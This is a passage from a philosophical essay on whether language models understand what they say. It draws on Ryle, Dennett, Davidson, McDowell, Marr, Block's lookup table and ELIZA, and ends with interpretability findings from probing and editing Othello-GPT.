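Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody knows how to establish the second premise. They add that if the "functions" include understanding questions, the argument concedes that models understand, and if the functions leave understanding out, it assumes what it was supposed to prove.

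The first half of the dilemma is right, and people often overlook it. Explaining how water boils doesn't show that nothing boils. The second half is hasty, because a sceptic can describe the facts neutrally, for example as producing text that readers take for a good answer, and then argue that we have no reason to appeal to understanding to explain them. This doesn't assume that models lack understanding, but the sceptic must still argue that the mechanistic explanation is good enough.

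Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call such arguments "Justaism", a word they take from Scott Aaronson. They answer "It's just a next-token predictor" as Keller and Eisenmann do, by arguing from evolution that the same reasoning would make human beings "just next-child producers". They grant that the human environment was richer than a body of text and may have done more to encourage thought. A simple objective also doesn't always produce a complicated system, since selection for reproduction produced moss as well as humans. The comparison therefore rebuts one argument against understanding in language models but gives no reason to think they have it.

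*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a closer comparison with the theory that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input. A child may learn to add partly because adding helps her predict the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". When she later does a sum, she carries the one and isn't trying to predict anybody's words. The reason we learned a skill therefore needn't play any part when we use it. The theory is an influential but unestablished hypothesis, and the example doesn't depend on it.

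The other slogan Hussain and colleagues discuss is "It's just a machine". In its extreme form, it means that cognition is human by definition, so attributing it to a machine is a category error. They accept that the argument is valid but consider the definition unproductive, because it would also have prevented biologists from studying cognition in animals. This reply does not answer Wittgenstein's subtler remark about what behaves like a human being.

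### Superfluous or impossible?

Grzankowski and colleagues sort the more careful arguments in two ways. Some conclude that a mental state is *superfluous*, because we can explain the behaviour without it. Others conclude that it is *excluded*, because the system lacks something that the mental state requires. Either kind can start from how a model was trained or from how it works. For understanding, the four arguments would go roughly like this:

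| | Understanding is superfluous | Understanding is excluded |
|---|---|---|
| From training | The model learned to imitate text by people who understood, and this is enough to explain its good answers. | Only someone who learned words by communicating understands them, and the model learned from text. |
| From mechanism | Multiplying matrices is enough to explain its good answers. | Only something with a body understands, and multiplying matrices involves no body. |

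According to Grzankowski and colleagues, a superfluity argument must meet two conditions. Accepting the debunking explanation must mean rejecting the mental one (*Competition*), and the debunking explanation must be the better of the two (*Better Explanation*).

Suppose a lease forbids all animals except fish. A tenant asks a model whether she may keep an axolotl, and the model answers that she may not, because an axolotl is an amphibian. Did the model understand the clause, or merely multiply matrices?

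The two explanations don't obviously compete. Matrix multiplication could be how the model understood the clause, just as the firing of neurons is how a lawyer understands it. On the second test, the matrix explanation assumes less, but that is an advantage only if the explanations are otherwise equally good. "It multiplied matrices" would have explained the answer "Yes, you may" just as well. It also doesn't help us predict how the model would answer a question about a goldfish, or about the axolotl if the lease made an exception for amphibians. If the model understood the clause, it should answer that both are allowed.

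A more specific explanation might do better. Perhaps, whenever a lease forbids animals, the model answers "No" and adds a fact about the animal in question. This explanation competes with understanding because it implies that the exception for fish played no part in the answer. If it is right, the model will also answer "No" about the goldfish, which we can check. Grzankowski and colleagues make the same point about tests of whether models can track other people's beliefs. When a sceptic predicts that a model will fail after small changes to such a test, the prediction comes from the hypothesis that the model relies on shallow pattern matching. It doesn't come from the fact that the model predicts tokens, which is compatible with both success and failure.

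Their case against the matrix explanation relies on its being uninformative, but interpretability researchers hope to find very informative explanations. Suppose they found a circuit that combines the exception in the lease with the classification of the animal. They could then predict the answer about the goldfish more precisely than someone who knew only that the model had understood. If informativeness decided the matter, good interpretability would make understanding superfluous. The answer therefore has to come from the first test. A circuit that applies the exception to the right animals is doing what a reader who understood the clause would do, so finding it gives us no reason to deny that the model understood.

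Debunking works better on what a model writes about itself. If its reply begins with "I completely understand your concern", the many letters and messages in its training text that begin this way are enough to explain the sentence. Grzankowski and colleagues accept a similar argument about reports of conscious experience. The tenant should therefore disregard the polite opening when judging whether the model understands, though she can still count its answer about the axolotl.

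The argument that a mechanistic explanation makes understanding superfluous also threatens human minds. A neuroscientist could in principle explain the lawyer's advice by the firing of her neurons, without mentioning that she understood the lease. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that the debunker must either accept that the reasoning debunks human mental states too or explain why mechanistic and mental explanations compete in a model but not in a person. Few people will accept the first option. Jerry Fodor, whom Grzankowski and colleagues quote, wrote that if his wanting is not literally responsible for his reaching, "it's the end of the world".

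A critic can choose the second option and say that we don't posit our own understanding in order to explain our behaviour. Each of us is somewhat familiar with it from our own case, and we attribute it to other people because they resemble us in body, upbringing and way of life. With a language model we have only the behaviour, so we should not posit more than the behaviour requires. This reply is reasonable, but the difference it identifies is in how much evidence we have. That supports caution about what models understand, but does not show that matrix multiplication and understanding compete as explanations of behaviour.

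Exclusion arguments don't need to pass the two tests, because their conclusion is that understanding is not even a candidate explanation. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it, since its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues raise two difficulties. First, training on human feedback may well teach a model to represent what its readers want, so the claim that it lacks communicative intent needs evidence. Second, what understanding requires is controversial. This second difficulty also applies to the argument that only something with a body can understand.

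These difficulties don't refute exclusion arguments, but they mean that anyone who makes one has to defend a theory of what understanding requires, and that theory has to be right about human beings too. A person who learned English only from print has also had unusual training, and the theory should explain why that does or doesn't affect whether they understand the language.

### The giant table

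In 1981 Ned Block described a machine whose mechanism does count against understanding. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place within, say, an hour. Whenever the user types something, the machine looks for a stored conversation that begins exactly as the current one has, and prints the next line. For an hour it converses as well as its programmers do.

We can estimate the size of the table. Suppose the user types only 100 words in the whole conversation, and that at each word there are about 10 sensible ways to go on. The machine needs a separate entry for each way the user's side could go:

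10 × 10 × … × 10 (100 times) = 10¹⁰⁰ entries

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store 10²⁰ entries. Nobody could build the machine, but Block only needed it to be possible in principle to show that behaviour alone does not determine whether something is intelligent.

If the tenant asked this machine her question, it would answer correctly, because a programmer who understood the lease had written the answer down. It would also be right about the goldfish, because of another entry. Nothing in the machine connects the two entries. If a programmer had mistakenly typed "mammal" for "amphibian" in one entry, all the others would stay the same. The programmers' understanding and a search for matching text fully explain why the answers are good. This explanation competes with the claim that the machine understood, because it accounts for every connection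 between the clause and the animals and places them all outside the machine.

Someone with an ability-based account of understanding can either accept that the machine understands for an hour or require that the ability extend to conversations nobody prepared. The second option seems better, because a user who types one more question after the hour is up gets no answer.

A small, real example is ELIZA, the therapist program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. If a user types "I am worried about my exam", a typical rule keeps whatever follows "I am", changes "my" to "your" and puts "How long have you been" in front, which produces the sensible question "How long have you been worried about your exam?" The same rule would turn "I am seven minus my umbrella" into "How long have you been seven minus your umbrella?" Knowing the rule lets us explain the sensible question and predict the absurd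 one. Many users nevertheless felt that the program understood them, a tendency that Hussain and colleagues mention is called the Eliza effect.

### How much do language models memorise?

Language models are trained on so much text that one might suspect they are smaller versions of Block's table. Millière and Buckner cite three studies from 2025 that bear on this. Prashanth and colleagues found that models reproduce some training passages word for word. Padmakumar and colleagues found that they also produce text that does not occur in the training data. Morris and colleagues found that models can memorise only a limited amount, which they estimate at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models.

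At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can memorise about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. A trillion words of English take up about 6,000 gigabytes, or 600 if compressed to a tenth of their size. So the model has room for less than a hundredth of even the compressed text, and Block's table would need far more space than that text. A model that does well on questions far outside what it has stored must be using regularities that hold across many cases.

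This rules out the table, but the regularities could still be shallow. Millière and Buckner describe a more sophisticated sceptic, who says that models fill in the gaps between memorised examples and do badly on cases unlike any of them. We can't settle that claim by measuring the models' storage, because it is about how far their abilities extend.

Relying on memory also doesn't always count against understanding. Hussain and colleagues complain that people who dismiss models as memorisers seldom show how much a given answer relies on memory, or why relying on it would be incompatible with thinking. A girl who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 may still understand multiplication, and we would doubt it only if she could not work out 17 × 8.

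### When does a mechanism rule out understanding?

Suppose researchers trace the model's answer about the axolotl and find that the exact question and answer occurred many times in its training text, and that the model gives the same answer whatever the lease permits. Then the answer is no evidence that the model understood the clause. Nor is it evidence if the words "forbids" and "animals" were enough to produce "No". But researchers might instead find that the answer depends on both the exception in the lease and the classification of the axolotl as an amphibian, and that changing either one changes the answer as it should. This explanation is just as mechanical as the other two, and could be just as complete, but it gives us no reason to withdraw the claim that the model understood.

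One difference is what the answer depends on. ELIZA fails on this point because its question would have had the same form whatever the user was worried about. A model also fails when a researcher forces its answer by raising the activity behind "No", which is a short circuit in Dennett's sense.

Block's machine passes this test, since a different lease would lead it to a different entry. It fails another test, which requires a mechanism to use the same parts across related cases. The parts that distinguish amphibians from fish in the tenant's question should also help answer questions about how to stock a pond or why frogs need damp skin. In the table, each of these answers has its own entry, which would stay the same if all the others were deleted.

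If a mechanism passes both tests, this way of explaining understanding away fails, but a critic can still say that understanding requires purposes or a willingness to take responsibility for what one says. The tests also apply to particular abilities, not to a model as a whole. A model may work out one answer and reproduce the next from memory, so finding that it had memorised the answer to the lease question would tell us little about whether it understands multiplication.

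## How have philosophers separated the explanation of mechanism from the attribution of meaning?

If a model's mechanism applies the right clause of a lease to the right animals, the mechanism gives us no reason to deny that the model understood the lease. But that doesn't tell us how the statement about the mechanism relates to the statement about understanding. In *How is mechanism conceivable?* (1985), Charles Taylor observes that we commonly expect science to explain everything people do in terms of nerves and body chemistry, yet are alarmed at what such an explanation would show about us. Several philosophers have argued that we can accept such an explanation without being alarmed, but they give different reasons, and so they disagree about whether looking inside a language model could ever show that it understands.

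### Ryle: rules that govern moves without choosing them

Ryle called mechanism "a mere bogy". He imagines a scientifically trained spectator who doesn't know chess and works out the rules by watching the pieces. The spectator concludes that the rules dictate the whole game and leave no room for intelligence. The players laugh at him. From the rules he can predict that a bishop will stay on squares of one colour, but not whether anyone will move it, or how far. The players will cite a rule to explain why the bishop stayed on white squares, but to explain why it went to a particular white square, they may say that it stopped the opposing queen from threatening the king. The tactical explanation presupposes the rules but doesn't follow from them.

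Similarly, Edward Gibbon may have obeyed English grammar throughout his history of Rome. When a sentence has a plural subject, we can predict a plural verb, but we can't predict from grammar which verb Gibbon will choose.

Ryle admits that the laws of physics are not much like the rules of chess, but the difference matters more than he allows. The rules of chess leave most moves open, whereas the laws of physics, together with the complete state of the board and the players, may determine every move, apart from chance. His billiards example has the same weakness. A forecaster who knows the weight and speed of the balls can predict where they will stop after one stroke but not how the game will go, because, unlike the neurophysiologist in Malcolm's argument, he knows nothing about the player.

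A language model's transformer design is like the rules of chess, since it permits almost any output. The parameters and the prompt, however, together fix the probability of each next token. Programs usually pick the token partly at random, but Ryle would not have looked for intelligence in that randomness. He called it a "silly view" that an action can deserve praise or criticism only if it is an exception to scientific laws.

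He is still right that people can use "why" to ask for different things. A trace of the calculation explains why the model wrote "No" when the tenant asked about her axolotl, but we have to read the lease to learn why "No" was the right answer.

### Understanding as an ability

Ryle had another reason for not looking for understanding among the causes of behaviour. He writes that "understanding is a part of knowing how", and that a single success never shows that someone knows how. A drunkard playing chess makes the one move that wrecks his opponent's plan. The spectators put it down to luck if most of his moves break the rules, if he would not repeat the move in the same situation or applaud it in someone else's game, and if he can't describe the threat it met. They judge him by what he could and would do, not by whether some hidden event accompanied the move.

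Ryle compares this with saying that a glass broke when a stone hit it because it was brittle. The stone's impact is an event, but brittleness is a liability to break when struck, not a further event that came before the breaking. Understanding is more varied than brittleness, because a chess player can show it by moving well, following another game, teaching a beginner or protesting when an opponent cheats.

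Dennett, who studied under Ryle, compares the mind to a bank in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*. A customer can be a financial genius without any idea of how the bank's machinery keeps track of her balance. She doesn't need to be a mechanist, let alone invent "anti-cash" with machinery of its own. Dennett adds that the mind is not so straightforward. One reason is that a bank and its customers have agreed on what counts as a balance, while there is no similar agreement about understanding.

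On Ryle's account, we would find out whether the model understood the lease by varying the question. We could ask about a goldfish, ask for a justification, or show it a neighbour's mistaken reading and see whether it objects. Language models fit one of his criteria poorly. He holds that in intelligent practice each performance modifies the next, so that the agent "is still learning", but a model's parameters normally stay the same while people use it. A tenant's correction can improve the model's later answers in that conversation, but it will not affect the next conversation unless the service stores it. This does not establish that the model understands nothing, since a man who can no longer form lasting memories may still understand chess.

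The main difficulty for Ryle is that abilities have causes. Glass is brittle because of how its atoms are bonded, and it seems reasonable to ask what gives a person or a model the ability to read a lease. Functionalists made that question central. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the widespread view that functionalism took over whatever was worth keeping in Ryle. Ryle can still accept that an ability has a cause, as long as we don't confuse the two. On this view, findings about a model's internals matter because they help us predict its performance. If researchers discover that a model stores a fixed answer to the tenant's question, they have good reason to expect it to fail when the lease changes, before anyone tests it.

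### Dennett: persons and their parts

In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Dennett distinguished explanations of a person from explanations of what goes on in parts of her. When a woman pulls her hand away from a stove because it hurts, we can say that she is in pain, where it hurts and that the pain made her react. Dennett argued that nothing more can be said about her as a person. To learn more, we have to turn to "the sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system", where we are no longer talking about her pain.

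Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, defends this early version of the distinction and complains that Dennett himself later abandoned it. She contrasts people with gases. The gas laws describe how the pressure and volume of a gas change together, and the motion of its molecules explains the same behaviour at a lower level. Hornsby thinks that what people do won't be explained again at a lower level in this way. If you get on a bus because you think it goes to Westminster, your thought shows why getting on was sensible. A description of events in your nerves leaves out what made it sensible.

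This protects the personal explanation from competition, but Hornsby says little about how nerves make it possible to act on a thought about a bus, which we also want to know. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this the *interface problem*. Psychologists often tackle it by splitting an ability into simpler ones. In a 1974 model of working memory, one component rehearses speech-like sounds, another handles visual and spatial information, and a third coordinates them. A person who does a sum in her head relies on all three, though none of them does the sum. The division could explain why she makes mistakes when someone talks to her, so the lower level sometimes explains what we notice about the person. It may explain her mistakes better than it explains why her reasoning was good when she got the sum right.

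Applying the personal/subpersonal distinction to language models requires something that plays the part of the person. *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) says the distinction still causes confusion, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces many of the disagreements to the concept of a person. If a person must be a rational, reflective agent whom we can hold responsible, the personal level excludes infants and animals as well as AI. Most cognitive scientists mean only an individual or a cognitive system by "person", and are willing to say an AI system has competence in a language.

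On this thinner notion, we can ask whether information belongs to the whole system or only to a part. We would normally say that someone believes oranges are not green if she leaves the oranges behind when we ask her for green fruit, even if she has never thought about it. Suppose a probe finds the information that oranges are not green in a model's activations, but the model keeps listing oranges among green fruits. Then the information is in the model but doesn't guide what the model does, so we should hesitate to say that the model believes it.

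### The same chess move from three stances

Two years later, Dennett (1971) asked in *Intentional Systems* how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. He distinguished three strategies, which he called *stances*. To compare them, suppose you have left your queen as bait where the program's bishop can take it. If the bishop does, you can force checkmate on your second move afterwards.

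From the *physical stance*, you would predict the chess computer's reply by recording its electrical state and using the laws of physics to trace the effects of your last move. Dennett says this would be a "pointless and herculean labor" but would work in principle. Only the physical stance would let you predict that the machine will print nothing because it is full of flood water.

From the *design stance*, you assume that the machine works properly and follow its program. Say the program considers each of its own moves, finds your most damaging immediate reply, and subtracts what it would lose from what it would gain. It counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5 and a knight as 3. For three of its moves the results are:

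Bishop takes queen, and you can't take anything back: 9 − 0 = 9

Rook takes knight, and you take the rook: 3 − 5 = −2

Pawn moves forward, and nobody takes anything: 0 − 0 = 0

If no other move scores higher, the bishop will take the queen.

From the *intentional stance*, you treat the machine as a rational opponent. You decide what it wants and what information it has, then work out its best move. You assume it wants to win and can see the board, so you predict that it will not take the queen. But it does take the queen, because the program examines only one reply and the checkmate comes after that. You can correct the prediction by supposing that the machine doesn't know about the checkmate, but to know that you should suppose this, you need to have seen its program or watched it fall into similar traps.

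The intentional stance is riskier than the physical and design stances. Dennett says its predictions fail when the design is not as good as we assumed, just as predictions from the design stance fail when something breaks. It was still the most useful stance against the best chess computers of 1971, which were too complicated for even their designers to predict by following the program. The best way to predict such a machine's move was to look for the strongest reply and expect the machine to play it.

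### Is understanding a matter of convenience?

Dennett wrote in the same essay that the decision to adopt the intentional stance "is pragmatic, and is not intrinsically right or wrong". He also said that something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. This seems to make minds depend on the observer. Suppose an engineer has software that traces the program so quickly that she can predict its moves without mentioning its goals, while her brother has to treat it as an opponent. It would be odd if whether the program wanted to win depended on which of them was playing against it.

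The example suggests an answer to the objection. The brother's use of the strategy depends on him, but its success does not. If the engineer treated the program as an opponent, her predictions would succeed as often as his. If she refused to, she might even miss what different programs have in common. Two chess programs with different code, running on different chips, may both protect a threatened queen. This similarity would not be obvious from separate traces of their circuits, but anyone who treats the programs as trying to win can see it at once.

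Dennett himself moved in this direction. In *Beyond persons*, de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble (2007) describe his 1971 position as blunt instrumentalism, the view that talk of beliefs is only a tool for prediction, and find realistic undertones in his 1991 paper "Real Patterns". There Dennett asks what it takes for a pattern to exist in the data rather than only in the observer's perception. On his view, as Goedecke summarises it in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, beliefs count as real because they are useful enough for predicting behaviour, even though they do not correspond to individual things in the brain.

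Goedecke sees the same problem in interpretability. He can't read German well enough to pick out the verbs, but a mind-reader who knew German could combine his brain's responses to the separate letters into a pattern that occurs whenever he looks at a German verb. The knowledge of German would be the mind-reader's. Likewise, a very sophisticated probe could "find" a concept that the model doesn't have. Goedecke's remedy is intervention, which can show that the model uses the pattern but not that using it amounts to understanding.

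Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues accept the pragmatic version for language models. In *Large Language Models* (2023), they propose that people attribute "real" understanding to one another because this simplifies complicated processes and helps to predict behaviour. They would therefore ask when it is reasonable to think of a model in this way, rather than whether it really understands. The proposal leads to useful experiments, such as asking a test question repeatedly, in several wordings, before drawing a conclusion. But a reasonable attribution can be false. The tenant may have good grounds for treating the model as understanding her lease until she learns that someone wrote out its answers in advance.

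Block's enormous table of conversations is the hardest case for Dennett's 1971 account. For an hour, the best way to predict the machine's replies is to treat it as a sensible conversation partner, so it meets that essay's definition of an intentional system, whatever is inside it. Anyone who thinks the machine understood nothing during that hour needs to add a condition about how it works.

### Davidson: one event, two kinds of description

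Donald Davidson tried to show that every mental event is a physical event although no law of physics mentions minds. Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), starts from three principles:

1. Mental events and physical events cause one another. If a man sees that a ship is approaching, the ship's approach has caused him to believe that it is.
2. Where one event causes another, a strict law covers them.
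3. There are no strict laws by which we can predict or explain mental events.

The principles seem inconsistent. If the ship's approach caused the belief, there should be a law connecting events of the two kinds, but under the third principle there is no such law. Davidson responds by distinguishing an event from the ways we describe it. Suppose the event that Mary regrets most was her car's collision with a wall. The collision falls under the laws of mechanics, but those laws don't cover what people regret. In the same way, the man's coming to believe that a ship is approaching falls under a strict law only if it also has a physical description. Since every mental event that interacts with physical ones must fall under some strict law, every such event is a physical event.

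This argument needs the third principle, which Davidson supports with an account of how we interpret people. We can't infer a person's beliefs one at a time from her actions. A woman who leaves her umbrella at home may believe that it will stay dry, want to get wet, or have forgotten about the weather. We choose the interpretation that makes the best sense of everything she says and does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*, Davidson held that we must try to find her "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". We must also be willing to revise our earlier interpretations when new evidence comes in.

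Physics has no such requirement, so physicists don't revise the measured charge of an electron to make its behaviour more reasonable. Now suppose that a certain state of the woman's brain has so far occurred whenever she believed it was raining. One day the state occurs, but everything else about her makes sense only if she believes it is dry. If a strict law linked the state to the belief, we would have to say that she believes it is raining, but we could not do so and still make sense of her. Davidson concludes that no law linking brain states to beliefs could be strict, though he can accept rough generalisations with exceptions.

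The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* describes Davidson's remarks in support of the principle as "loose ruminations", and his step from norms to the absence of laws is indeed unclear. It is also unclear how much it matters whether the laws are strict. Biology has few laws without exceptions, but a doctor can still learn a great deal about a patient's health from a heart scan.

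Another difficulty is that the mental description seems to add nothing to the causal explanation the laws provide. If the woman's belief causes her to take an umbrella only because it is also a brain event of a certain kind, critics ask what difference it makes that it was a belief. This matters to Davidson because he held, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* puts it, that explaining an action by reasons is a form of causal explanation. He had good grounds for this view. A man who opens a window may want both to cool the room and to annoy a colleague, but act on only one of these wishes. It is natural to say that this wish made him open the window.

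For a language model, Davidson's view allows the same event to be both a change in some activations and the model's realising that an axolotl is an amphibian. But a list of activations alone would not settle whether the model had realised this. Suppose researchers train a probe to detect whether the model takes a statement to be true, and they label their examples by how the model answers questions and what it then concludes. On a new statement, the probe's output is "true", but the model denies the statement, argues against it and makes plans that would fail if it were true. On Davidson's view, we should ask which interpretation makes the best sense of all this, with the probe's output as one piece of evidence. That output has no special authority, because the labels used to train the probe were themselves based on interpretation.

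Charity could also make interpretation too easy. If the model answers that the lease forbids an axolotl, but that it allows one when the question is slightly reworded, a generous interpreter can usually invent a subtle difference between the questions. When the interpreter needs many such excuses, it is better to conclude that the model had no settled belief about the lease.

### Reasons, causes and McDowell's frog

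If we ask why a lawyer thinks the tenant may not keep an axolotl, we may want to know what caused her to think so or what justifies it. Wilfrid Sellars (1956) separated these questions by saying that when we describe someone as knowing something, we place her in a "space of reasons", where people justify what they say. The exception clause could be a good or bad reason for the lawyer's opinion. A blow on the head could cause her to have the correct opinion, but neither the blow nor the firing of a neuron could be a reason for it.

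John McDowell took up the distinction between personal and subpersonal levels and also applied it to creatures that don't give reasons. His example was "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain", a 1959 study of vision by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues. McDowell (1994) pointed out that such a study is about parts of a frog passing information to other parts. We can also ask what the frog sees. Because frogs are not persons, he called the two levels "froggy" and "sub-froggy".

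De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble explain the difference through two questions about a frog. The first is why the frog put out its tongue, and the answer is "to catch what it saw as a fly". The second is how light on its eye made its tongue move, and the answer is a diagram of nerves. The diagram gives an *enabling* condition, something that makes it possible for the frog to see the fly, but not a *constitutive* condition, which would tell us what seeing a fly consists in. To say that, we need to mention the frog, the fly and what flies are to frogs, namely food.

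De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble extend the argument to artificial agents with a simulation by Randall Beer (2003). Beer's agent moves left and right along a line while circles and diamonds fall towards it. It has seven distance sensors and a small network of artificial neurons, and a process modelled on evolution selected agents that caught circles and avoided diamonds. The best one succeeded more than 97% of the time. Beer analysed it in mathematical detail and found no part that served as a circle detector. He suggested that we might do without notions like representation. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble reply that Beer himself needs to call the agent a circle-catcher to say what his equations explain. They doubt that anyone who saw only the equations could work out what the agent was doing.

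The reply is right about how we find out what to explain, but it proves less than they want. A meteorologist also needs the word "storm" to say what her equations are about, and storms don't perceive anything. Unlike a storm, Beer's agent can get things wrong. If it lets a circle fall past, it has failed at what it was selected to do. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble treat a history of adaptive evolution as sufficient for being an agent and leave open whether it is necessary. The training of a language model resembles such a history in some ways, but we would have to argue that the resemblance is close enough to make the model an agent.

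A more general difficulty is telling which conditions constitute understanding and which only enable it. McDowell would count a circuit that applies the lease's exception as an enabling condition, while defenders of a model-based account will say that such a circuit is part of what understanding is. The distinction doesn't settle this dispute, because the two sides apply it differently.

Even so, a missing enabling condition can count against an attribution. If someone has cut the frog's optic nerve, the frog doesn't see the fly, however well it aims its tongue. And if a model's answer about the axolotl did not depend on the exception clause, the clause was not the model's reason, even if the answer cites it. But finding all the right wiring in a dish would not show that a frog sees anything. The wiring would have to be at work in a frog that was dealing with its surroundings.

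Language models fit this picture awkwardly. Unlike a frog, a chatbot can produce reasons, and it does so in almost every conversation. But it is much less clear that a chatbot has surroundings in which anything is food or danger to it, as flies and herons are to a frog.

### Marr's levels and what they leave out

In his work on vision, David Marr (1982) distinguished three levels of analysis: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and its physical workings. Two people can solve the same problem by different procedures. To add 47 and 38, one person adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1 and gets 8 tens. Another adds 40 and 30, then 7 and 8, then 70 and 15. Both get 85. Either procedure can run on a brain or a chip, and we can't immediately tell from a complete list of the chip's voltages which one it is using.

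Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, applies the three levels to language models. Like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, he thinks the procedure is the least understood, but he thinks the top level is clear, since models predict the next token. He compares calling a model a pattern-matcher with calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain the shape of the valley. Ku and colleagues (2025) use the same levels more practically, to organise experiments that study models with methods from cognitive science.

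Kelly is probably wrong that the top level is so clear. Pretraining rewarded predicting the next token, but when an assistant answers the tenant, we could equally describe its problem as applying a lease to an animal. Researchers will need a description of that sort to find the procedure, just as nobody could discover how a person adds if they knew only that her task was to please her teacher.

Interpretability can contribute most to questions about understanding at Marr's middle level. LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the two programs that predict how far an object falls, differ in their procedure, which is the difference that matters on a model-based account. But Marr's framework doesn't include the premise that using the equation counts as understanding. One can also describe a pocket calculator at all three levels without implying that it understands arithmetic.

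McDowell has a related objection to Marr's criticism of J. J. Gibson, a psychologist who studied how animals perceive what their surroundings offer them. Marr thought Gibson had left out the computations involved in vision. McDowell replies that Gibson was trying to say what it is for an animal to see something as food or as a place to hide, whereas Marr's computations explain what makes this possible. If McDowell is right, one could explain a language model at all three of Marr's levels and still not have said what it would be for the model to understand a lease.

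Kelly makes a similar distinction. He holds that a model can reproduce the patterns of good reasoning without being in the position of a reasoner, whose claims rest on evidence that others can trace. This description fits a model that answers from its parameters and invents a source, but it fits less well when a model is given a lease, quotes the clause and changes its answer when the clause changes.

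The views differ about what follows if researchers find out how the model arrived at its answer about the axolotl:

| View | Could internal findings confirm that the model understood? | Could they defeat the claim? | When do they leave it untouched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding is an ability | Indirectly, by showing that it would succeed in cases nobody has tried | Indirectly, by showing that it would fail in them | When they make no difference to what it can do |
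| Personal and subpersonal levels | No, though they can explain how it was able to understand | Only if they show that the information does not guide the whole system | In most cases, because they concern its parts |
| Intentional stance | No, because successful prediction is what counts | Yes, if they reveal a flaw that makes the predictions fail | As long as the predictions keep succeeding |
| Interpretation guided by rationality | Not alone, but they can support one interpretation over another | Not alone, for the same reason | When the best overall interpretation stays the same |
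| Reasons and enabling conditions | No, because they show only what makes understanding possible | Yes, if something necessary is missing or the stated reason played no part | When a different mechanism would have served as well |
| Marr's levels | Only with a premise about which procedures count as understanding | Only with such a premise | When the findings concern hardware that could run any procedure |

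## What have researchers found inside language models?

The example of the tenant's axolotl is invented, but researchers have traced in detail how models produced some real answers. They began with small networks and with tasks that were already fully understood, such as a board game or a sum, because they could check their findings against the known rules. Later they turned to commercial models, where they can't check their findings this way.

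### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can change the colour of discs several squares away, so a list of moves does not directly show the current colour of each disc.

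Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It received each game as a series of tokens such as "C5" and "F4". There were 60 possible tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start of the game. Nothing in the input indicated that there was a board, that the tokens named squares, or that C4 is next to C5. The model's only training task was to predict the next move. Li and colleagues got their clearest results from a version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, which could teach it the rules but no strategy.

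On games outside its training data, this network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the copy's top choice was illegal only 0.02% of the time on the missing games. The copy cannot have memorised those games, but they partly resembled the ones it was trained on, because the four openings are mirror images of one another and different sequences of moves can lead to the same board.

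Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which take weighted sums of the activations, got more than 20% of the squares wrong at every layer. Nonlinear probes, which are small networks, had an error as low as 1.7%, at the seventh of the eight layers. This accuracy depended on something Othello-GPT had learned, and not just on the probe's flexibility, because the same kind of probe never got its error below 25% on a network with random parameters.

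The probes did not show whether the network used this information, so Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different state for one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting an error for each legal move missing from the predictions and each illegal move included. Across 1,000 positions that could occur in play, the average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. Across 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the average was 0.06. The edited activations therefore controlled the predicted moves even for boards that could not have occurred in training.

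The linear probes' failure depended on how the researchers had labelled the discs. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for "black", "white" and "empty". If a network encodes "mine", the same activation stands for black on one move and white on the next, and a linear probe's weighted sum cannot reverse its answer every other move. A probe can therefore miss information that the network encodes because the researcher has chosen the wrong labels.

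The new labels also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding the direction for "mine" to the activations, and these edits left an average of 0.10 errors. The team could also erase a disc by adding the direction for "empty".

### Many local rules

These experiments show that Othello-GPT encodes the board and uses it, but not how it computes the board. It can't replay the game one move at a time, as a simple computer program would, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves.

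The network doesn't always seem to use the whole board to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move on, the correct set of legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board did, and that this became more common towards the end of the game. A shortcut could work well by then, because there are few empty squares and each is more likely to be a legal move. But editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed the moves it predicted, so it probably combines the shortcut with the board.

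Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for the rules behind individual neurons. For each neuron, they built a decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board whose answers predict the neuron's activity. The trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Many of these neurons respond when a particular pattern of discs makes a particular square a legal move.

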